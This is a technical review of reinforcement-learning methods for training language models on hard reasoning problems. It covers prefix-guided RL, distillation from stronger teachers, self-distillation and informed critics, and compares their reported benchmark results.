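The theorem covers only perfect policies. It does not show that an imperfect policy improves on the original problems as it improves on the prefixed ones, which is what matters in practice. The second assumption may also fail when people write the solutions, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge for POPE.

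### Learning a solution backwards

Setlur and colleagues use a puzzle to show how much prefixes can help in the worst case. The model has to write a string of $H$ binary digits, and only one string earns a reward. A model that guesses at random has a $1/2^H$ chance of success per attempt, or about one in a million with 20 digits.

With prefixes, the model can learn the string backwards. Given the first 19 digits, it guesses the last one right half the time and soon learns it. Given the first 18, it has to guess only the 19th, because it already knows the 20th. If the model remembers each success perfectly, each digit takes two attempts on average and the whole string takes about 40. The number of attempts therefore grows linearly with the string's length, rather than exponentially as it does without prefixes.

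This result compares PrefixRL only with plain RL. The prefixes come from the correct string, so SFT on that one string would solve the puzzle at once. Unlike the algorithm in the experiments, the one in the proof uses prefixes of every length, learns to estimate future rewards, and half the time takes the next token from the trace instead of from the policy.

Zhang and colleagues construct a puzzle for BREAD in which SFT also fails. A student takes random steps of length one along a line and earns a reward for reaching a point $K$ steps away. An expert gets there in $T$ jumps that are too long for the student, so the student learns nothing from SFT on the expert's path. By walking randomly, the student needs about $K^2$ steps to reach the point, or about 10,000 when $K = 100$.

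Now suppose the student learns backwards from each of ten evenly spaced places where the expert landed. Each stretch of ten takes about 100 steps, so the whole path takes about 1,000. The student can benefit from the expert's intermediate positions even though it cannot copy the jumps between them. The theorem covers a simplified version of BREAD that memorizes successful paths.

Setlur and colleagues also bound how far PrefixRL can fall short of the best policy after $T$ updates with $N$ completions each:

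$$J^* - J(\bar\pi_T) \;\le\; O\left( \sqrt{\frac{D_{\text{KL}}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_0)}{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{N} \log \frac{T|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}} \right)$$

Here $J^*$ is the best possible average reward, $\bar\pi_T$ is the average of the trained policies, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and $\mu$ is the policy that reproduces the traces. The set $\mathcal{F}$ contains the reward estimates the algorithm can learn. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.

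According to the paper, if finding each trace took at most $R$ attempts, the divergence in the first term grows only as $\log R$, which is about 14 for a million attempts. But this treats $\mu$ as the starting model restricted to its correct answers, whereas the theorem assumes that $\mu$ always writes one particular trace. The paper's appendix defines the divergence for that policy as the negative log-probability of the trace. If the trace has 10,000 tokens with a typical probability of 0.9 each, the divergence is about 1,050, so the guarantee can be much weaker than it would be with a divergence of $\log R$.

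### Back-generalization

Setlur and colleagues also trained models only on prefixed problems and tested them on the originals. Accuracy rose first at prefix lengths close to those used in training, then at shorter ones, and eventually without any prefix. They call this *back-generalization*. It was slower when all the training prefixes were very long, but accuracy without a prefix still improved within 800 steps. Zhang and colleagues had seen a similar effect in 2025, when training with 40% of each solution as a hint raised accuracy without hints.

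One explanation is *stitching*, in which the model learns to finish from certain states and sometimes reaches those states by itself. This could happen even if the model treated every state separately. Setlur and colleagues found that training on prefixed problems also changed how the model began the original problems, which can happen only if learning spreads through shared parameters. Qu and colleagues' explanation of POPE also allows for this, since it relies on different texts leading to similar internal states.

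The model could learn a strategy other than the one in the prefix. On one problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and the model initially used it in about 90% of its completions. During training, it used the theorem less and less and turned to a strategy based on a theorem of Dirichlet, which had appeared in fewer than 2% of its attempts. Its answers without a prefix changed in the same way. Setlur and colleagues tracked these strategies by searching for keywords and studied only two problems this way.

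In another experiment, they replaced the prefix with a different problem and its full solution. The training problem was about game schedules in a sports league and the one in the prompt was about friendships in a group of people, but both depend on how many connections each member of a network can have. Training this way raised pass@4 to 63% on the league problem and 60% on the friendship problem. Training on the league problem alone raised its pass@4 only to 18% and had little effect on the friendship problem. An unrelated problem in the prompt gave no such benefit. This suggests that the content of the prefix matters, though three problems are too few to show how general the effect is.

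### Compute and test scores

Setlur and colleagues include the compute used to find the traces in their comparisons. With that included, PrefixRL reached the same training reward as SFT-then-RL, the strongest baseline, with about half the compute. Its final accuracy on the original training problems was about 45 points higher than the baselines' with the Llama model and 30 points higher with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Part of the saving comes from shorter rollouts. The model writes only the rest of each prefixed solution, so PrefixRL sampled fewer than half as many tokens per batch as plain RL.

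PrefixRL also improved the Llama model on competitions outside the training set, raising its pass@1 from 38.2% to 61.3% on AIME 2025 and from 29.2% to 49.4% on HMMT 2025. On AIME, its lead over SFT-then-RL at equal compute was smaller, at 12%. PrefixRL also beat LUFFY.

The SFT in this baseline used only one trace per problem, or 1,000 in all. SFT improved pass@1 after RL, but pass@64 began to fall after about 100 RL steps, and entropy dropped as low as 0.01. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that more traces would reduce this problem, though collecting them would take more compute.

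### Other ways to set the prefix length

POPE and PrefixRL fix their prefixes before training begins. Four related methods change the length as training goes on:

| Method | How it sets the prefix length | Does it train on the prefix? |
|---|---|---|
| POPE | Shortest tested prefix that leads to a success | No |
| PrefixRL | Three random cuts, at 40–80% of the trace | No |
| BREAD | Binary search after every plain rollout fails | No |
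| AdaBack | Adjusts the length for each problem during training | No |
| Prefix-RFT | Random length, with a lower limit that falls over time | Yes, on a fifth of its tokens |
| MOER | Same share for every problem, falling from 100% to 10% | Yes |

BREAD divides the teacher's solution into ten parts and first gives the model half of them. It lengthens this prefix if every new rollout fails and shortens it if every one succeeds, stopping when the group contains both successes and failures. On NuminaMath-CoT, a large set of competition problems, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 64.7% with BREAD, 53.7% with SFT-then-RL and 47.5% with GRPO. On the easier MATH set, BREAD and SFT-then-RL scored nearly the same, at 84.3% and 84.6%.

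*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdaBack, which looks for the shortest part of a solution that still helps the model. On pairs of grade-school problems joined into one, AdaBack may even work better from the base model than after SFT. Qu and colleagues argue that AdaBack has to adjust the length of the revealed part because it trains models that write short answers, whereas a reasoning model backtracks towards the beginning by itself.

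Prefix-RFT, which Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling*, replaces one of the eight rollouts with a prefix of a teacher's answer and the model's completion. The prefixes are all long early in training, but their minimum length falls along a cosine curve, so shorter ones become more common. The update reinforces the model's completion and the 20% of prefix tokens at which the policy's entropy is highest. Training on many more of the prefix tokens made the model copy the teacher's long answers without improving as much.

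Limozin and colleagues point out that Huang and colleagues took their SFT baselines from the LUFFY paper. Prefix-RFT's reported average of 51.8% on the six mathematics tests is slightly below the corrected result for SFT alone. Prefix-RFT also raised pass@2048 on AIME by 6.67 points, but that is two problems out of 30, and random guessing would solve about 87% of AIME problems given 2,048 attempts at each.

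One of their experiments seems to contradict POPE and PrefixRL. When they used the prefix as guidance but did not train on it, performance fell to about the level of plain RL, possibly because only one rollout in eight had a prefix and the training set was not limited to problems the model almost never solved. The base model may also have backtracked less than the reasoning models in the other two papers. But BREAD does not train on the prefix either, and it worked with ordinary instruction-tuned models, so a difference in backtracking is probably not the whole explanation.

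*MOER* gives the model the teacher's full reasoning for the first 50 steps and then shortens the prefix along a cosine curve. If the completion is wrong, MOER replaces it with the teacher's full trace, so the guided example is always correct. Without this replacement, the average on the six mathematics tests fell from 49.1% to 46.2% and training eventually collapsed, probably because a failed completion can give the whole text a negative advantage, which pushes the model away from the correct prefix too.

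MOER also treats the completion as off-policy, because the model would rarely have reached that point without help. This made answer lengths more stable but raised the average by only 0.2 points. A version that always used the full trace averaged 48.6%, so shortening the prefixes added little in mathematics. MOER's rerun of Prefix-RFT averaged 44.3%, well below the published 51.8%, which suggests that Prefix-RFT is sensitive to set-up details.

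### Why supervised fine-tuning gave such different results

SFT did poorly in the POPE experiments, yet SFT-then-RL was the best method in mathematics in Limozin and colleagues' corrected comparison. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | POPE | PrefixRL | Corrected comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions used for SFT | Human-written, for hard problems | The model's own, 1,000 in all | DeepSeek-R1's, about 46,000 in all |
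| Main starting model | Already writes long reasoning | Already fine-tuned on long reasoning traces | Not yet trained on long reasoning traces |
| Problems used for RL | Failed in 128 attempts | Failed in 512 attempts | Mixed difficulty |
| SFT-then-RL compared with plain RL | Hardly any better on hard problems | Better | Much better |

No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so any explanation is an inference. The kind of solution probably matters a lot. Human solutions tend to be short and leave out the checking and false starts that a reasoning model relies on. Nath and colleagues found that SFT on human solutions reduced the number of problems a model could solve in 16 attempts. DeepSeek-R1's traces show the whole reasoning process. A model that has not learned to reason at length has much more to gain from them than Qwen3-4B-Instruct would from a few hundred human solutions.

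The number of solutions and the difficulty of the problems probably matter too. A model can memorize a small set of solutions, and its attempts during RL then vary little. A model trained on 46,000 traces from problems of mixed difficulty can learn methods that work on many problems, so it already earns frequent rewards when RL begins.

Zhang and colleagues provide some direct evidence that the effect of SFT depends on the problems and the size of the model. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding SFT before GRPO raised accuracy on MATH from 59.0% to 77.4%, but lowered it on the harder NuminaMath-CoT from 34.7% to 24.2%. With the 3-billion-parameter model, SFT helped on both. In another test, SFT on 1,000 difficult problems with DeepSeek-R1's traces cut the smaller model's MATH score from 49.4% to 40.8%, so traces from a strong reasoning model are not always enough to improve accuracy.

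Broad SFT and prefixes may also work well together. The Llama model in the PrefixRL experiments had already had five passes of SFT on long reasoning traces, so its plain RL baseline was a form of SFT-then-RL. PrefixRL still did much better than this baseline on the problems the model had failed 512 times. A developer could use SFT to teach long reasoning and then use prefixes for the problems that remain unsolved. Neither paper tests this on the model and data from the corrected comparison, so the size of the benefit there is unknown.

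## Where the solutions come from, and the reliance on stronger models

POPE needs people to write solutions, and PrefixRL needs the model to find its own. Most of the other methods need a second model, usually a much stronger one. A frontier developer may have no stronger model to use, and a student that learns by imitation may never outperform the model it imitates.

### Who supplies the help

| Method | Form of help | Source |
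|---|---|---|
| LUFFY, ReLIFT, SRFT, HPT, Prefix-RFT, MOER | Reasoning traces, whole or in part | DeepSeek-R1 |
| SGPO | Strategies | DeepSeek-R1 |
| OnePO | Medical answers | GPT-5 Chat |
| Guide-GRPO | Hints | GPT-4o, reading human solutions |
| PICO | Attempts written jointly with the student | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, shown a correct solution |
| SuperRL | Reference solutions | People, DeepSeek-R1 or other models, depending on the dataset |
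| SASR | Reasoning chains | Other language models |
| NuRL, SAGE | Hints | The student itself, shown the answer or a solution |
| POPE | Prefixes | People |
| PrefixRL | Prefixes | The student itself, by repeated sampling |

SuperRL takes its solutions from the most varied sources. Liu and colleagues used the step-by-step answers in GSM8K and the expert solutions in LIMO. For PRM12K, they added model-written solutions with correct final answers. HiTab has answers but no worked steps, so they had a large model such as DeepSeek-R1 write the reasoning and kept only traces that reached the right answer. They list the need for expert solutions as one of SuperRL's limitations.

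For SASR, Chen and colleagues replaced the datasets' standard solutions with model-written reasoning, which gave consistently better results. The reasoning for GSM8K came from a public distilled dataset, and the reasoning for MATH came from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is small but still three times the size of the student model.

Only the methods in the last three rows of the table work without a second model, and even these are not fully independent of other models. The Llama model in the PrefixRL experiments had already learned to reason at length from a public collection of traces before it began searching for its own.

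### Distillation inside an RL loop

The methods in the first row could be seen as a more complicated form of distillation. The student sees a stronger model's solutions, learns to write like that model, and scores higher. Yan and colleagues argue that LUFFY leaves the model free to discover new solutions, but the LUFFY-trained model's answers were far closer to DeepSeek-R1's wording than those of a model trained with plain RL. If this is distillation, it is not a very efficient form, since finishing SFT before starting RL gave better mathematics scores. SFT-then-RL also did better on HiTab, where it reached 38.6%, about twice SuperRL's score.

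*Reuse your FLOPs* makes the usual objection to distillation, that methods driven by a teacher inherit the limits of the teacher's ability. This is plausible for pure imitation, but a hybrid method also has a checker, which rewards any correct answer whether or not the teacher would have written it. The student can therefore find a more reliable method than the teacher's for problems the teacher can solve. When the teacher can't solve a problem, there is no correct trace to add and the hybrid falls back on ordinary RL, so the student can exceed the teacher's limits only as far as RL alone can take it.

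The shared test setting cannot show whether the teacher's ability limits the student's. Its training set contains only problems that DeepSeek-R1 solved, and the students are too far below their teacher's level for such a limit to affect them. LUFFY's model scored 29.4% on AIME 2024, while a May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1 scores 91.4%.

Student models sometimes outperform their teachers. OnePO's medical model did, but a model trained by RL without a teacher also outperformed that teacher, so a hybrid method was not necessary to do so.

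Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, provide a more demanding case. At NVIDIA, they fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on data that included DeepSeek-R1-0528's answers to all the programming problems. They then ran RL in stages, one domain after another. The student has about a fiftieth of the teacher's 671 billion parameters:

| Test | Student after SFT, % | Student after RL, % | Teacher, % |
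|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 63.1 | 74.6 | 73.3 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, medium problems | 7.0 | 10.5 | 7.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 81.1 | 83.3 | 87.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 34.5 | 43.1 | 57.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 68.3 | 69.6 | 81.0 |

On LiveCodeBench v6, the student scored about 10 points below its teacher after SFT and slightly above it after RL. The student also passed the teacher on the medium LiveCodeBench Pro problems, but it stayed behind on AIME 2025, SWE-bench Verified and GPQA-Diamond. Size is probably part of the reason, because GPQA-Diamond requires a lot of factual knowledge and RL on verifiable problems adds little of that. But the student also stayed behind on AIME, where answers are as easy to check as programs, so having a checker does not make a student likely to pass its teacher.

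This was SFT-then-RL, so it isn't evidence for mixing the two. None of the hybrid experiments in mathematics shows a student outperforming a stronger teacher. SASR's 1.5-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o on Knights and Knaves, 42% to 33%, but GPT-4o was a general-purpose baseline with no special training on those puzzles.

### Finding solutions by repeated sampling

A developer without a stronger model can sample from the model being trained until an attempt succeeds, then keep that attempt. This is called *rejection sampling*, and it takes $1/p$ attempts on average when the success rate is $p$.

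Finding solutions by repeated sampling takes a manageable amount of compute for moderately hard problems, but quickly becomes impractical as problems get harder. If an eight-billion-parameter model writes 10,000 tokens per attempt and solves each of 1,000 problems once in 1,000 tries on average, finding one solution per problem takes about 10 billion tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, that is $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, more than twice the estimate for a whole LUFFY training run. At a success rate of one in a million, it takes a thousand times more. The unluckiest of 1,000 equally hard problems also takes about 7.5 times as many attempts as the average one.

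Lucky guesses also become a serious problem. Suppose a model finds a sound solution to an AIME problem once in a million attempts, but otherwise guesses evenly among the 1,000 possible answers. About 999 of every 1,000 solutions that pass the checker will then be guesses, and a prefix cut from a guess may not lead to a sound solution. Real models do not guess evenly, but as problems get harder, a correct final answer becomes weaker evidence of sound reasoning.

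PrefixRL avoids much of this cost when earlier runs have already produced a correct solution, and *Reuse your FLOPs* reports that the solution can also come from another model family. The Llama model learned the hard problems about as well from Qwen3-4B-Instruct's prefixes as from its own, and the Qwen solutions took less compute to find. Llama's solutions also helped Qwen. Llama scored lower than Qwen on AIME 2025 before training (38.2% against 48.1%, according to the PrefixRL and POPE papers), so the model that supplies a prefix apparently needs to have solved that particular problem but does not need to be the better model overall.

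### Prefixes from weaker models

*Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses prefixes that are mostly bad, to keep the model's attempts varied. When a model continues text it didn't write, its probability is spread over more possible next words, so it may try approaches it otherwise wouldn't.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set. The prefixes came from two small models of other families, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. Each small model writes a full solution, which the method splits into steps $s_1, s_2, \dots$ at line breaks and periods. It then measures the large model's average entropy $\bar H$ on each step and cuts after the step

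$$L^* = \arg\max_L \left( \bar H(s_L) - \bar H(s_{L+1}) \right)$$

The large model's uncertainty drops most sharply at this point, presumably because the model has adapted to the unfamiliar text. During GRPO, each problem comes with its prefix 20% of the time.

The scores are averages over the six mathematics tests, without prefixes:

| Model and training | pass@1, % | pass@128, % |
|---|---|---|
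| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 27.8 | 72.2 |
| GRPO | 38.3 | 67.8 |
| GRPO with Llama prefixes | 38.2 | 69.1 |
| GRPO with Gemma prefixes | 39.0 | 70.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, untrained | 26.5 | 72.7 |
| GRPO | 40.1 | 69.3 |
| GRPO with Gemma prefixes | 40.1 | 71.2 |

Training with Gemma's prefixes recovered about two-thirds of the pass@128 that Qwen2.5-7B lost under GRPO, and somewhat over half of what the mathematics model lost. Neither model returned to its untrained score, so the method limits the loss of coverage but does not extend coverage beyond the base model. With Llama's prefixes, the model scored slightly below ordinary GRPO up to 16 attempts and above it only from 64.

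Shen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash grade 200 prefixes from each small model to see whether they contained useful ideas. Most gave no substantial guidance or were wrong and misleading. Prefixes from Qwen2.5-1.5B and from Qwen2.5-7B itself were more accurate but helped less, with pass@128 of 67.2% and 68.8%. Shen and colleagues conclude that unfamiliarity matters more than correctness.

That may be right, but the other ablations make effects of one to three points hard to trust. Raising the share of problems with prefixes from 20% to 50% removed nearly all of the pass@128 gain, yet raising it to 100% brought some of it back. Cutting the prefixes at random steps gave 70.2%, only half a point below the entropy rule. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is sensitive to settings.

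They also report fewer groups in which every rollout gets the same reward. But the average training reward fell, so some of the new mixed groups probably came from easy problems that a misleading prefix made harder. A misleading prefix is unlikely to produce the first success on a problem the model has never solved.

### A teacher that scores the student's own text

On-policy distillation, in which a teacher scores every token of the student's own rollouts, has worked well as a first stage before RL. Its general loss is

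$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left( \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D\bigl( P_T(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \bigr) \right)$$

where $D$ is a measure of the difference between two distributions, such as the KL divergence, and $P_T$ is the teacher's prediction for the next token. The teacher's prediction is a fixed target, so training changes only the student's.

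With an ordinary teacher, $P_T$ is $\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$, the prediction of a separate and usually larger model. That model has to run throughout training and share the student's vocabulary. A developer whose own model is the strongest available has no such teacher.

*On-policy self-distillation* (OPSD) removes the second model. The teacher is the student itself with a worked solution $r$ added to its prompt:

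$$P_T(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) = \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, r, y_{<t})$$

A model usually judges the next step better when it can see the solution. In SDPO, a method related to OPSD, the teacher sees feedback on the student's finished attempt, such as an error message from running the student's program. Neither method needs a stronger model, but OPSD still needs a source of solutions.

### Asking the student to match what it cannot see

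The weakness of OPSD is that the teacher knows something the student does not. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, show that its loss splits into two parts:

$$L_{\text{OPSD}} = L^* + I(Y_t; R \mid X, Y_{<t})$$

$L^*$ measures how far the student is from the teacher's *average* prediction over all the solutions the teacher might have been shown. The second term is the mutual information between the next token and the solution, which measures how much seeing the solution changes the teacher's prediction. The student cannot reduce this term by reasoning better, because its prompt does not include the solution.

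Suppose a problem has two equally good openings, one algebraic and one geometric, and reference solutions use each half the time. A teacher that sees the solution always picks the matching opening. The student's best policy is to give each opening a probability of 0.5, which makes $L^*$ zero. But the loss on that token is still $\log 2$, or 0.69, whichever solution the teacher saw, and each update pulls the student towards one opening. The student can lower the loss further only by memorizing which solution goes with which problem.

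The equation alone does not prove that OPSD is harmful. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the extra term leaves the average gradient unchanged, so its effects would cancel if each problem had many different solutions. They argue that the deviations accumulate in real training, which uses individual examples, often with a single solution each. The result also assumes a fixed teacher, but an OPSD teacher can change along with the student.

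The experiments support the concern. With OPSD, validation accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. Over 100 steps, the model increasingly referred to a "reference solution" that it had never received. In one answer, it calculated a result and then expressed doubt because the result did not match the imaginary solution. The divergence between student and teacher dropped briefly and then stalled, whereas it fell steadily with a separate teacher that was given only the problem.

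SGPO, which matches predictions in a similar way, also worked better when it skipped the tokens that the extra information changed most.

For tasks with many steps, the damage can be worse. Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, trained agents to complete tasks by writing code that calls other software. In the worst case, self-distillation made the agent perform worse than the untrained model. One agent, given an instruction in its prompt, took two turns to find the most frequent artist in a list of recommendations. After OPSD and without the instruction, the agent had learned the teacher's confidence but not the knowledge behind it. It also took two turns, but it searched the wrong data, declared the task complete before computing anything, and submitted a variable that did not exist.

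Their alternative puts the instruction back into the prompt. When too few rollouts succeed, a second model reads the failures and a reference solution and writes a short instruction. The agent tries again with the instruction, and GRPO trains on those attempts with the instruction still in place, much as in SAGE. In relative terms, average scores were 7% to 58% higher than with GRPO across three models and two sets of tasks. However, the second model also wrote the reference solutions, so the method again depends on a helper that can solve the tasks.

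Su and colleagues also examined which turns the instruction had influenced. In 78% of successful rollouts on tasks the base model did not solve, exactly one turn accounted for at least a fifth of the total influence, and no rollout had more than three such turns. Nearly all the benefit to the agent without the instruction came from the other turns, where the model favored the same action under both versions of the prompt. This is encouraging for long tasks made up of many ordinary steps, but less so for a mathematics problem that the model fails because it is missing one idea, since that idea transfers least.

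### Keeping the reward in charge

In Yang and colleagues' own method, RLSD, the checker determines whether each rollout's tokens become more or less likely, and the informed teacher determines only by how much. On five tests of reasoning about images, an eight-billion-parameter model trained with RLSD averaged 4.69 points higher than the untrained model, and RLSD scored higher after 200 steps than GRPO did after 400. But RLSD rescales GRPO's advantages, which are all zero in a zero-reward group and stay zero after rescaling.

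Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, propose showing the solution only to a value function, or critic. This is PPO's baseline network, which predicts an attempt's eventual reward. If $z$ is the hidden information, $V$ the critic's prediction and $R$ the final reward, the advantage of token $t$ is

$$A_t = R - V(x, y_{<t}, z)$$

A reference solution written beforehand does not depend on the token being scored, so using it in the baseline leaves the expected update unchanged. The student therefore still maximizes the ordinary reward and is not trained to imitate a better-informed model. Feedback on the student's finished answer depends on the tokens in that answer, so this method cannot use the error messages that SDPO can.

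The solution improves the critic's accuracy. To judge a half-filled Sudoku, an ordinary critic has to check whether the entries so far are compatible with a full solution, which means solving much of the puzzle. If the critic is given the completed grid, it only has to compare the entries with it. Better predictions make the updates less noisy and show more precisely where an attempt went wrong.

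Venkatraman and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct in four experiments. In two of them, the informed critic saw the answers to a mixture of reasoning puzzles, and in a third, on Sudoku, it saw the solved grid. In the fourth, a program-reasoning task, it saw only the student's other attempts and their rewards, so that version needs no outside solution. The informed critic led to higher rewards than an ordinary critic in all four, with the largest gain in Sudoku, and to higher rewards than GRPO's group average wherever they compared the two. These rewards were measured during training, in two or three runs each.

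This method is safe because it is unbiased, but that also limits it on problems the model never solves. The expected update is the same as in ordinary RL, so it is still proportional to the success rate $p$. In the earlier example of twenty choices, if an attempt got nineteen right and failed on the last, a perfect critic would assign that final mistake an advantage of −0.5. GRPO would assign it zero if the rest of the group also failed. But the model produces such an attempt only about once in a million tries, exactly as often as a complete solution. Most attempts go wrong early, when the predicted chance of success is already close to zero, so they teach the student almost nothing.

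Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VASPO*, combine an informed critic with an informed teacher. The critic sets the advantages, and the teacher can scale some of the positive advantages up or down by at most 20%. They found that a solution improves the critic's predictions most near the end of an answer, while the teacher's predictions differ most from the student's near the beginning, so the two complement each other. Over six mathematics tests, VASPO beat PPO by 2.6 points on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 1.8 on a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model. Plain OPSD lowered both models' scores.

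These methods make better use of solutions that a developer already has. The developer still needs a person, another model, or a great many samples to get the first success on a problem far beyond the model's ability.

### What released models do

Open-weight developers have mostly kept SFT and RL in separate stages, and *DeepSeek-R1* is the best-known example. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying RL alone to a base model. R1-Zero learned to check its own work, but its answers were hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek added a small SFT stage at the start and later combined RL with rejection sampling and more SFT.

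DeepSeek trained its smaller models without RL by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on R1's output, using about 800,000 examples for the Qwen models. It reported that they outperformed small models it trained directly with RL. This fits the evidence on coverage, since a small model has fewer successes of its own for RL to reinforce. The largest model in a family cannot be trained this way, because the family has no larger model to supply the solutions.

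Nemotron-Cascade is broadly similar, with SFT on another developer's model followed by RL. Wang and colleagues say the SFT stage supplies basic skills for RL to improve. Neither recipe adds a teacher's traces to the RL updates the way LUFFY and SRFT do.

The choice of a teacher model depends on permission to train on its output as well as on its ability. DeepSeek released R1 under a license that allows such training, which helps to explain why so much of this research uses it. Closed models can be more restrictive. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing ones. A company that builds a commercial model on hints or traces from a closed teacher may therefore face a contractual problem that an academic group testing an idea can more easily overlook.

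People can also help without writing solutions. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes RL on five sets of expert-built tasks from the data company Surge AI, covering software, complex instructions, tool use, charts and documents. Rewards came from programs or written grading criteria. The model was NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super, an open model that uses 12 billion of its 120 billion parameters for each token. Training on the software tasks raised its score on SWE-bench Pro V2 from 86.9% to 92.1%. Training on single requests with many constraints raised its score by 8.3 points on a test of long conversations, where it had tended to stop following earlier instructions.

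Here the outside contribution is a good problem and a reliable way to grade it, so no teacher's ability limits the student. However, the starting model was already strong and could presumably earn rewards on many of the tasks from the beginning. To use this approach on problems the model never solves, experts would also have to write easier versions that lead up to them. Curricula in competition mathematics face the same difficulty.
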